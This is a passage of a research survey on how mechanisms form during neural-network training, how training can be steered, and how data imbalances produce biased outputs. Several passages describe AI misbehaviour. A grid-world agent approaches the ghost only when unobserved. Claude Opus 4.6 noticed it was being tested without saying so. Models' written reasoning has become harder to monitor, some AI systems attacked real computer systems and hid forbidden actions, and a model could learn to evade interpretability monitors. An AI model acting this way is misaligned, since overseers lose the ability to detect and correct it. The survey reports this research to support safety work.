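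Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads the models relied on by replacing the heads' outputs with averages that carried no information about the current prompt. Disabling either induction heads or function-vector heads reduced accuracy. But some heads scored highly as both types, so part of the damage from disabling induction heads could have come from losing function-vector heads. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when the strongest induction heads were left intact. In the smallest model, the two types had about the same effect on accuracy.

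This refutes the idea that induction heads are the main way larger models learn a task from examples in the prompt. It weakens Olsson and colleagues' result much less, because they measured the gap in loss between early and late tokens. On that measure, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Researchers had been using "in-context learning" to refer to two abilities that depend on different heads.

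In Pythia, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. They did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming, and some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

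Biderman and colleagues cite this study as showing that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise each task in their weights. That description fits the handwriting experiments better, because the function-vector heads in this study still take the task from the prompt.

### What stays the same between checkpoints, sizes and seeds

A finding about one head in one finished model is of limited use if the head has a different function in the next model. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training. The circuit for the task with John and Mary works in three stages. Some heads detect the name that appears twice, others pass on a signal that directs attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output or lowers the score of the repeated one.

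Individual heads joined and left this circuit during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads compensated, and the model still solved the task. The circuit's three stages were much more stable than its individual heads. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect on the answer passed through the expected heads at each stage. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage, with no sudden shift after the circuit had formed. The larger models used much the same procedure, but with more components.

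A claim that a particular head copies the name can become false later in the same training run, even though the model still follows the same procedure. The evidence covers one family of models and tasks simple enough for small models to do. Harder tasks may have many solutions, and different models might learn different ones.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott studied how models distinguish the two meanings of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it in nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. The mechanism formed at a similar time in every seed, with the largest changes in attention between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, but its location varied. The head that attended most strongly was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

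Rivière and Trott also checked whether the heads were doing what they seemed to do. When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the main 14-million-parameter model attended to "of", because it had mostly been attending to whatever word came before. Another head still attended to "friendly". Disabling these two heads clearly reduced the small model's ability to separate meanings. In the 410-million-parameter model, disabling the best candidate heads had an effect about one thirtieth as large, and no detectable effect by the last layer. This is probably because other heads do similar work, so a weak effect from disabling a head does not prove that the head does nothing.

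The table gives the amount of training after which each mechanism appeared, with Pythia's steps converted at 2.1 million tokens each.

| Mechanism | Models | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Olsson and colleagues' models | 2.5 to 5 billion |
| Induction heads | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | soon after 2 billion |
| Heads that copy the correct name | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | 2 to 8 billion |
| Heads that attend to "marinated" or "friendly" | Pythia 14M, nine seeds | 2.1 to 4.2 billion |
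| Function-vector heads | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | about 34 billion |

The window that Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 for the formation of induction heads was nearly right for Pythia, a family of models built by another group. Someone training a similar model today could reasonably predict that induction heads will form within the first few billion tokens. What determines this timing is less clear. All Pythia models use the same architecture and batch size and nearly the same data, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these factors. Tigges and colleagues favour the explanation that models learn skills in order of how often the data requires them.

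The table also shows that several different mechanisms form in the same short window, so a mechanism appearing at the same time as an ability is poor evidence that it causes that ability.

### Forecasting behaviour from attention patterns

If researchers understand a model's internal structure, they should be able to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. The training data included no strings like "())(", which passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule.

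All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new ones, most fell into two clusters, one for each rule. The researchers then examined attention patterns on familiar strings only. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where the string up to that point had more closing brackets than opening ones, such as the third position in "())(". Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings, and this held separately for two-layer and three-layer models. Attention patterns also improved forecasts for models that had not been used to fit the forecasts, beyond what the training settings could explain.

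The same approach worked for 79 language models that turned statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" moves "does" to the front. A model could learn to get this right by moving either the main clause's verb or the first verb. On sentences where these two rules gave different answers, models with a head that attended to the main clause's "does" tended to move the main clause's verb, as grammar requires.

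To test whether the bracket heads caused the behaviour they predicted, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models whose heads had always attended to the violations became less accurate on the new strings. In other models, the heads had attended to either the violations or the remaining positions, depending on how the string ended. These models became more accurate, which showed that their heads had interfered with the nesting rule despite predicting it. In the question models, disabling the predictive heads made almost no difference.

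A structure can therefore be a reliable sign of a rule without helping to carry it out. Biderman and colleagues cite the study as one that confirmed a link between a mechanism and a behaviour, but the link it confirmed is only a correlation.

Causal tests run only on ordinary data might also lead researchers to wrongly dismiss a mechanism. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even though it could greatly change the answers to new strings in the same population. The effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24.

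Li and colleagues also found a probable leftover from early training. A few one-layer models classified the new strings by their first bracket alone, although this shortcut would have failed on half of the familiar strings that should be rejected. Other one-layer models passed through a similar phase during training. The researchers suspect that these few models had learned to suppress an old circuit on familiar data but not elsewhere. If so, a circuit with no visible role in ordinary use can still determine how a model behaves in unusual cases.

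These forecasts predict what a finished model will do, not what a training run will produce. They also depended on hundreds of comparable models and knowledge of the candidate rules, and a developer with one large language model has neither.

### Jumps that a smooth loss curve hides

When induction heads form, they affect so many tokens that the average loss curve shows a bump. A skill used on fewer tokens might form just as suddenly without visibly changing the average. Linear networks learn patterns one after another, each in an S-shaped step, and the sum of enough such steps at different times is a smooth curve.

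Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these steps without deciding in advance which skills to track. Separating the loss into a curve for each example helps, but one example can need several skills. In 257 + 168, the tens digit of the answer depends on adding 5 and 6 and also on carrying 1 from the units. The researchers therefore also split each example's loss by the direction in which the weights moved. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

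$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x) \rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights $\theta$ moved along $b$. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions, and the slopes are −2 and 1.9. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.19. The example's loss falls by only 0.01 in total, which hides both changes.

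Kangaslahti and colleagues' method uses checkpoints to find the directions in parameter space along which the loss has the sharpest curvature, and discards those that did not lower the loss over the whole run. It then groups examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction. On a model trained to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit, while grouping them by direction also recovered the skill of carrying. They also report groups with a recognisable shared skill in English text.

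This gives reason to doubt that a smooth loss curve means nothing sudden is happening, but it does not establish that all learning is sudden. The researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when an example's loss changes pace most sharply. Even a gradual curve has such a moment, so the evidence for a breakthrough is that related examples have theirs at the same time. The method finds jumps only after they happen, so developers cannot yet use it to predict which skill will come next.

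### Readable structures that misled researchers

Researchers have to name the groups that such a method finds, and people easily read meaning into a group of examples. Interpretability researchers have made this mistake before. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class, such as dogs, and in 2015 they looked like a promising way to understand a network. According to Biderman and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that these class-selective neurons harmed performance, and Ranadive and colleagues explained them in 2023 as a remnant of early training.

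The neurons did respond to single classes, which made them easy to interpret, but it was a mistake to conclude from this that a good classifier depends on them. The finding does not count against circuits that have passed a causal test, and it does not settle whether the neurons were useful earlier in training.

Many researchers now look for features with sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

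$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a candidate feature, and $a_i$ is its strength on the current token. Researchers read the passages where $a_i$ is largest and try to name what they have in common. If the passages are all about cooking, for example, researchers label the direction "cooking".

According to Biderman and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that this procedure also gives plausible features for transformers whose weights are still random. One likely reason is that an untrained network still passes on information about its input. The word "lamb" produces a different vector from the word "table" even if the weights are random, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "lamb" that training did not produce. Finding a readable feature therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned it, though trained models may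 have features that untrained ones lack.

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose showed that autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features. They varied the autoencoder's seed, whereas Rivière and Trott varied the language model's. The result is evidence against treating the features one autoencoder learns as the definitive list of what a model represents, though any single feature may still carry real information.

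Such cases lead Biderman and colleagues to ask how to separate three sources of apparent structure: patterns in the data, the model's processing, and the researcher's imagination. They cite Méloux and colleagues (2025) among those who have raised this problem. One control is to apply the same method to a copy of the model with random weights. If people found 70% of the trained model's features meaningful and 65% of the random copy's, training could account for only a small part of the result. A second control is to test the finding on new data. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that neurons in the language model BERT could seem to represent simple concepts because the researcher had looked at too narrow a set of sentences.

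These controls can rule out an explanation, but a structure that passes them may not be one the model uses. Class-selective neurons came from training, so they might well have passed a comparison with random weights, even though they made the networks perform worse.

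## Steering training through internal mechanisms

Researchers can change a training run so that a structure never forms in the network, or forms early, and check which abilities change. This tests whether the network needs the structure to develop those abilities. Developers might be able to use the same methods to choose which structures a network contains. Biderman and colleagues complain that most interpretability research describes a model's computations without asking how to train a chosen mechanism into it, but a few groups have tried to do this.

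### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical links, a pattern they call syntactic attention structure. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may attend from "nests" to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly".

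In ordinary runs, syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards the models improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a paired ungrammatical one. This order suggests that the attention heads that track syntax help a model learn grammar. Earlier researchers had also found that removing such heads from a finished model did more damage than removing others. But by Saphra's tailbone argument, the damage may only mean that other parts of the network had become entangled with the heads. Across seeds, models with more syntactic attention were also no more capable, which is another reason to doubt that the heads help.

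Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss on hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that an automatic parser marks as grammatically dependent on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. For example, $\lambda = 0.001$ would add 0.2 to the loss on a passage with 400 grammatical links and an average $\gamma$ of 0.5.

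The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the team fine-tuned each model on them before testing it.

| Syntactic attention during training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
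| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the heads throughout training lowered the grammar score by 7 points, and the sudden improvement in grammar never occurred. Entanglement cannot explain this result, because the heads never formed and so the rest of the network could not come to depend on them. The result is therefore stronger causal evidence than any test on a final checkpoint.

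It would still be too strong to call syntactic attention necessary for grammar. The suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over chance on BLiMP, where guessing scores 0.50, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost. The penalty may also do harm that has little to do with grammar, since it discourages attention to words that are useful for other reasons. Encouraging syntactic attention left the BLiMP score unchanged and made everything else much worse.

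The timing of the intervention mattered as much as its direction. Under suppression, the loss dropped sharply early on, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a competing strategy, perhaps one that uses all the words in a passage regardless of how close they are to the hidden one. Lifting the penalty at step 3,000, before the drop, gave a slightly better model than ordinary training, though the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. When they lifted it long after the drop, the burst of syntactic attention never came. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models. A developer who adjusts a run without knowing what the network is learning could easily pick the worst time.

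### Choosing where a network learns

Developers might also want to control where in the network an ability forms. If everything a model knew about dangerous viruses sat in one known group of units, they could remove that knowledge by deleting the group. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method meant to confine knowledge to a chosen part of the network in this way.

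In ordinary training, the error on any example can change any weight. Gradient routing lets the developer block some of these changes for chosen examples. The procedure computes gradients backwards from the loss, and for each connection from a unit $v$ to a later unit $u$ the developer sets a number $\alpha_{vu}$:

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

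The sum covers all the units that $v$ feeds into, and the tilde marks a masked gradient. Ordinary training has $\alpha = 1$ everywhere, and $\alpha = 0$ blocks the gradient. Suppose that for the token "virus" the loss has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to unit A and 0.3 with respect to unit B. If the developer masks A for this token, the weights feeding A get no gradient through A, while those feeding B learn as usual. The model still uses both units to make its prediction, because the mask affects only learning.

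In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Theirs compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers, and they routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the list and 5 to 9 to the other. They also added a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate network to rebuild pictures from the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same picture every time. An autoencoder trained only on one group of digits can usually rebuild the other group too, so this separation doesn't usually happen by default.

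One experiment routed the gradient for a single token, "California", in a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever that was the next token, the gradient could pass through only one number in the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had not been routed, and raising it made the model write about California.

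Cloud and colleagues call this spread absorption and suggest how it works. Training on the routed examples builds a useful feature in the chosen region. Because the whole network takes part in every prediction, the feature also reduces errors on related examples that nobody labelled. Training on those examples then does little to build the same feature elsewhere.

Absorption would give gradient routing an advantage over filtering out unwanted text before training, because filtering removes only the text that labels identify. To test this, Cloud and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added units to the network, routed selected tokens from labelled forest stories to them, deleted the units after training and repaired the model with brief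 fine-tuning. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. When all of them were labelled, filtering made the ability hardest to restore by training on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and a more serious target, biology knowledge. The team routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight MLP layers, and later deleted those units. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text for 32 steps to repair it, then tried to restore its biology knowledge by training for 20 steps on two biology texts, and recorded the lowest loss during those steps.

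| Text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After repair and attempted relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology texts relevant to weapons | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same texts, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone did slightly more damage to web text than to biology, so the units had held much more than virology. After the repair, the loss on biology was still 0.182 higher than at the start, which means that the typical probability of the correct token was about 17% lower, compared with about 3% lower on web text. The second row shows that the effect reached beyond the 20 tokens. The model still predicts biology texts too well to have lost the subject, although Cloud and colleagues call these results striking. Loss on text is also an indirect measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

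Routing can also help when developers can check only some of a model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid. In most episodes, the training procedure had no information about which of the two the network had reached, but the network's input showed which squares were under observation. Ordinary training penalised observed visits to the ghost and rewarded all other visits to either object. The resulting network avoided the ghost when the ghost's square was under observation, but went to a nearby ghost when its square was unobserved.

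For the routed version, Cloud and colleagues gave the network two modules, one updated only by observed visits to the diamond and the other only by observed visits to the ghost. After training, they used the diamond module alone. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation. They caution that this requires a single module to act sensibly by itself, which may not be possible in more complex systems. In all the experiments, the results were also sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask, so each new use would probably need its own trial and error.

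### Examples that help at one stage and hurt at another

Every developer already chooses training data, so steering with data, unlike masking gradients, doesn't require changing the training procedure. To build a particular mechanism this way, a developer needs to know which examples contribute to it, and when in training. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, but most give each example a single score for the whole run.

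Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that a single score can mislead. They take a checkpoint and sample many nearby settings of its weights that still have a low loss. If the settings that do better on example $i$ also tend to do better on example $j$, then giving $i$ more weight in training should help with $j$. The estimate is

$$\text{influence}(i, j) = -\,\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

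where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the losses on the two examples. A negative value means that $i$ helps with $j$.

Their predictions come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. The theory describes an idealised learner that keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrives. Such a learner can move abruptly from one kind of solution to another. During the move, the covariance gains an extra term:

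$$\pi\,(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the old solution, and $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences in loss between the old and new solutions on examples $i$ and $j$. If the differences are 2 and 1, the term is 0.5 when the two solutions are equally probable and about 0.02 when one of them has a probability of 99%. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and the peak should be highest for the examples on which the two solutions' losses differ most.

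Lee and colleagues checked this on the two-layer linear network that learns broad categories before narrow ones. Training on "dog" improved the network's performance on "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but worsened it later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. They found a similar pattern when they retrained the network without "dog". When they left an example out for only a short part of training, the effect was largest if that part coincided with the example's peak influence.

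Pythia models showed comparable shifts. The influence of repeated word patterns on one another grew from about step 128 to about step 30,000 and then declined. Very early in training, learning either opening or closing brackets helped the model learn the other, but this influence soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

Lee and colleagues also found that, in a small language model, giving repeated patterns more weight just as induction heads began to form sped up the heads' formation significantly more than doing so earlier. Together with the BERT experiments, this suggests that networks have short periods when a change has an unusually large effect, although both sets of experiments used small models.

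### Working backwards from a structure to the data

If researchers can measure how data affects a model's structure, they can try to reverse the calculation. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, choose a change in internal structure and calculate what change in the training data should produce it. They summarise the structure in a list of measurements $\mu$, such as how much an attention head's weights can vary before the loss rises. A table $\chi$ records how each measurement responds to a small increase in the weight of each kind of data. If $h$ lists the data weights, then

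$$d\mu = \chi\,dh \qquad \text{and} \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse of the table, which picks the smallest change in the data that achieves the target.

Suppose there are two measurements and two kinds of data. Adding one unit of data A raises the first measurement by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, while adding one unit of data B raises both by 1. To raise the second measurement by 1 without changing the first, a developer would add one unit of B and remove half a unit of A. This calculation assumes that the measurements change in proportion to the amount of data added or removed, which is safe only for small changes.

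Wang and Murfet first applied this to induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They measured how the heads responded to each token in a large part of the training data, and found one direction that linked tokens in repeated patterns to the induction circuit. They then retrained the model with the loss on those tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four, using four seeds for each setting.

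When repeated patterns were given zero weight in training, induction heads almost never formed. With a weight of two or four, they formed earlier and matched patterns more strongly. Models trained in the ordinary way usually had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas those with fourfold weighting often had three. Changing the weight did control the formation of induction heads, but this is an easy case, because anyone who knows what an induction head does could guess that none will form if repeated patterns no longer count.

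A harder test used Li and colleagues' bracket task, in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit all the training data. Wang and Murfet needed a theory to predict which rule training would tend to produce. Singular learning theory provides one through the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which measures how fast the volume of acceptable weight settings around a solution shrinks as the permitted increase in loss shrinks. If halving the permitted increase cuts the volume to a quarter, $\lambda$ is 2, and if it cuts the volume to an eighth, $\lambda$ is 3. A low $\lambda$ means that many weights can vary with little increase in loss.

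After $n$ examples, the idealised learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the solution's loss. This resembles the compression account of simplicity bias. When two solutions fit equally well, only $\lambda$ matters. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1 in $\lambda$, the simpler solution is about 10,000 times as probable, leaving out smaller terms. A developer who wants one rule should therefore look for data that raises the other rule's $\lambda$.

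Wang and Murfet measured 30 trained models to find such data. Strings that are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))", seemed to put the nesting rule at a disadvantage. Strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but with more closing than opening brackets up to most points in the string, seemed to do the same to the counting rule. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding them gives the network no evidence about which rule is correct.

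They trained 100 new models on each of three datasets and tested them on strings that separate the rules. On these strings, a model scores near 1 if it checks nesting and near 0 if it only counts. Average accuracy was 0.310 with the original data. Extra almost-nested strings lowered it to 0.004, and all 100 models learned to count. Extra almost-equal strings raised it to 0.497.

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, but only the first happened by the predicted mechanism. The almost-nested strings raised $\lambda$ for models that used the nesting rule and barely changed it for the others. The almost-equal strings lowered $\lambda$ for every model, most of all for those that used the nesting rule, whereas the theory predicted that they would raise it for the counting models. Wang and Murfet suspect that they had changed the data too much for the proportional approximation to hold. The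 theory also assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions the idealised learner would favour. There is some evidence for this assumption but no proof.

This is close to design for one outcome but well short of it for the other, which a developer would probably want more. In this toy problem, it would be simpler to add strings like "())(" to the training data with the correct label. The method would be most useful when nobody has examples where a good rule and a bad one differ. But Wang and Murfet could measure the two rules only because they already had models that had learned each of them, and a developer training one large language model doesn't have such models.

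### Internal signals in large training runs

The gradient routing and patterning experiments used models of at most 0.7 billion parameters. With larger models, companies mostly use interpretability to watch for problems. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will use checkpoints and records of changes made during training to assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers.

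*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal vectors into sentences. The method trains two copies of a language model, one to describe an internal vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so the case studies needed confirmation from other methods, which the paper provides.

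If a developer adds such a tool's readings to the loss and penalises a model whenever they look bad, the model could learn to represent the same thing in a form that the tool misses, leaving the problem in place but undetected. In the BERT experiments, the penalty on syntactic attention similarly reduced that attention, but the models recovered some of their grammar by other means. Gradient routing avoids a direct penalty of this kind because it leaves the loss unchanged and controls only which weights learn from which data.

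Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to solve practical safety problems directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

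This is partly because models have become harder to supervise by reading what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

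Lindsey expects interpretability to help catch such behaviour during training and deployment, trace its causes and anticipate how training will shape later models. Biderman and colleagues complain that companies' needs steer the field towards explaining what finished models did, and monitoring and tracing fit that description. Anticipating the effects of training is much closer to what they want. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

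## How imbalances in data become unequal behaviour

Fairness researchers usually start by comparing a model's outputs for different groups of people, then look for the cause of any difference. An imbalance in the training data is often part of the cause. But the difference in outputs can be larger or smaller than the imbalance, and it can appear even when the data is balanced.

### Four ways to compare groups

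Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and 100 people from each of two groups apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 16 |
| Rejected, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Rejected, would default | 40 | 64 |

Researchers could compare the two groups in several ways:

- Error rate: the share of decisions that are wrong. It is 20% in both groups.
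- Demographic parity: the model approves the same share of each group. Here it approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so it fails.
- Equalised odds: among people who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default. Here it approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both groups, so it passes.
- Calibration: a score means the same thing in every group. If the model gives everyone it approves an 80% chance of repaying, it is right about group A, where 40 of 50 would repay, but wrong about group B, where only 16 of 32 would.

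A smaller share of loan applicants would repay in group B than in the other group. If the model approves, in both groups, the same share of applicants who would repay and the same share of those who wouldn't, a larger share of its approvals in group B will be mistakes. The model can therefore be fair by one measure and unfair by another, so a forecast of its fairness has to specify the measure.

### Bias amplification

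Bias amplification, unlike these measures, compares the model's decisions with its training data. According to the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a model that predicts a label at different rates for men and women amplifies bias only if those rates differ from the ones in its training set.

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues introduced the term in 2017, in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They studied models that identify the activity in a photograph and who is doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking, but the trained model identified the cook as a woman in 84% of cooking pictures, an amplification of 17 percentage points.

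Training a model to be right as often as possible can make it exaggerate a pattern like this. Suppose the photographs are so blurred that nobody can tell who is cooking. A model that always answers "woman" is wrong 33% of the time. A model that answers "woman" at random in 67% of cases matches the data's proportions but is wrong 44% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours the first model, which never predicts a man. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) argues more generally that even the best possible classifier may have to amplify bias if its input features predict the class less well than the overall class frequencies do.

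*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found flaws in the original measure. It doesn't distinguish between types of amplification, such as predicting cooking because an image shows a woman and predicting a woman because an image shows cooking. It also ignores how common each group is overall. Suppose a dataset shows 800 men and 200 women, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are cooking. Most of the cooks are men, but a woman is more likely to be cooking than a man is (20% against 7.5%), so the data links cooking to women.

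Their replacement looks at one direction at a time. To measure how a person's group affects the predicted activity, it takes the difference

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{model predicts the activity} \mid \text{group}) - \Pr(\text{activity} \mid \text{group})$$

for each group, reverses the sign for groups that the data links negatively to the activity, and averages the results. If the model predicted cooking for 25% of these women and 6.5% of the men, the differences would be 5 points and −1 point, and the amplification would be $(5 + 1)/2 = 3$ points. A negative result means that the model has dampened the bias.

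A bias amplification score of zero means only that the model is as biased as its data. If one group has the better outcome more often in the data, a model with no amplification will reproduce that difference and violate demographic parity.

### When the group is easier to recognise than the class

To study when amplification occurs, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built image datasets whose bias they could control. They randomly assigned each kind of object to one of two classes. They then created two groups by inverting the colours of some pictures, as in a photographic negative. In one dataset they inverted 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other, so inversion was a useful but unreliable clue to the class.

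Networks trained on this dataset amplified the bias most early in training. They quickly became accurate on pictures whose colouring was typical of their class, but improved slowly on the others. Amplification fell as the networks learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly each time the researchers lowered the learning rate.

The likely explanation is the same shortcut learning that makes a classifier mistake a duck on a lawn for a land bird. Inversion is easier to recognise than the objects, so using it reduces the loss fastest. To test this, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, training networks to detect whether a picture was inverted and using the object to determine the group. Early in training, these networks dampened the bias instead of amplifying it, but most of the dampening later disappeared.

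In a further test, each picture blended two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. The networks dampened the bias when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when the group photograph was much clearer than the class photograph. Because the researchers varied the visibility directly, this is good evidence that the relative difficulty of recognising the class and the group is a cause of amplification.

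Biderman and colleagues report that amplification "correlates with model capacity", but Hall and colleagues found a V-shaped relationship. Very small networks amplified bias strongly, probably because they could learn only the easy clue. Medium-sized networks amplified it least, and larger ones amplified it more, perhaps because they could use both clues to become more confident. Training set size showed the opposite pattern, with less amplification for very small and very large sets. A developer who knows only that a model is large therefore cannot tell whether making it smaller would reduce amplification.

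The study covers image tasks with two classes and artificial groups. Applying its main result to people would require knowing how easily a network can recognise, say, gender compared with occupation. Hall and colleagues point out that measuring this may mean building a model that predicts a sensitive attribute, which developers may want to avoid.

### Prompts and settings in image generators

For image generators, the training data's bias is harder to determine. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, warn that many claims that generators amplify bias compare generated pictures with real-world statistics. This comparison cannot show whether a generator exaggerated the bias in its training data or copied it.

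They also summarise a 2024 study by Seshadri and colleagues that did compare Stable Diffusion's output with its training data. The generator seemed to exaggerate the gender stereotypes in the data, but the training captions were detailed, while the test prompts were short and did not mention gender. If captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "a female mechanic at work", the pictures whose captions say only "mechanic" will show mostly men. A generator that faithfully reproduces those pictures will seem to exaggerate the stereotype when someone compares its output with all the pictures of mechanics. Correcting for this mismatch between captions and prompts removed much of the apparent exaggeration, but not all of it.

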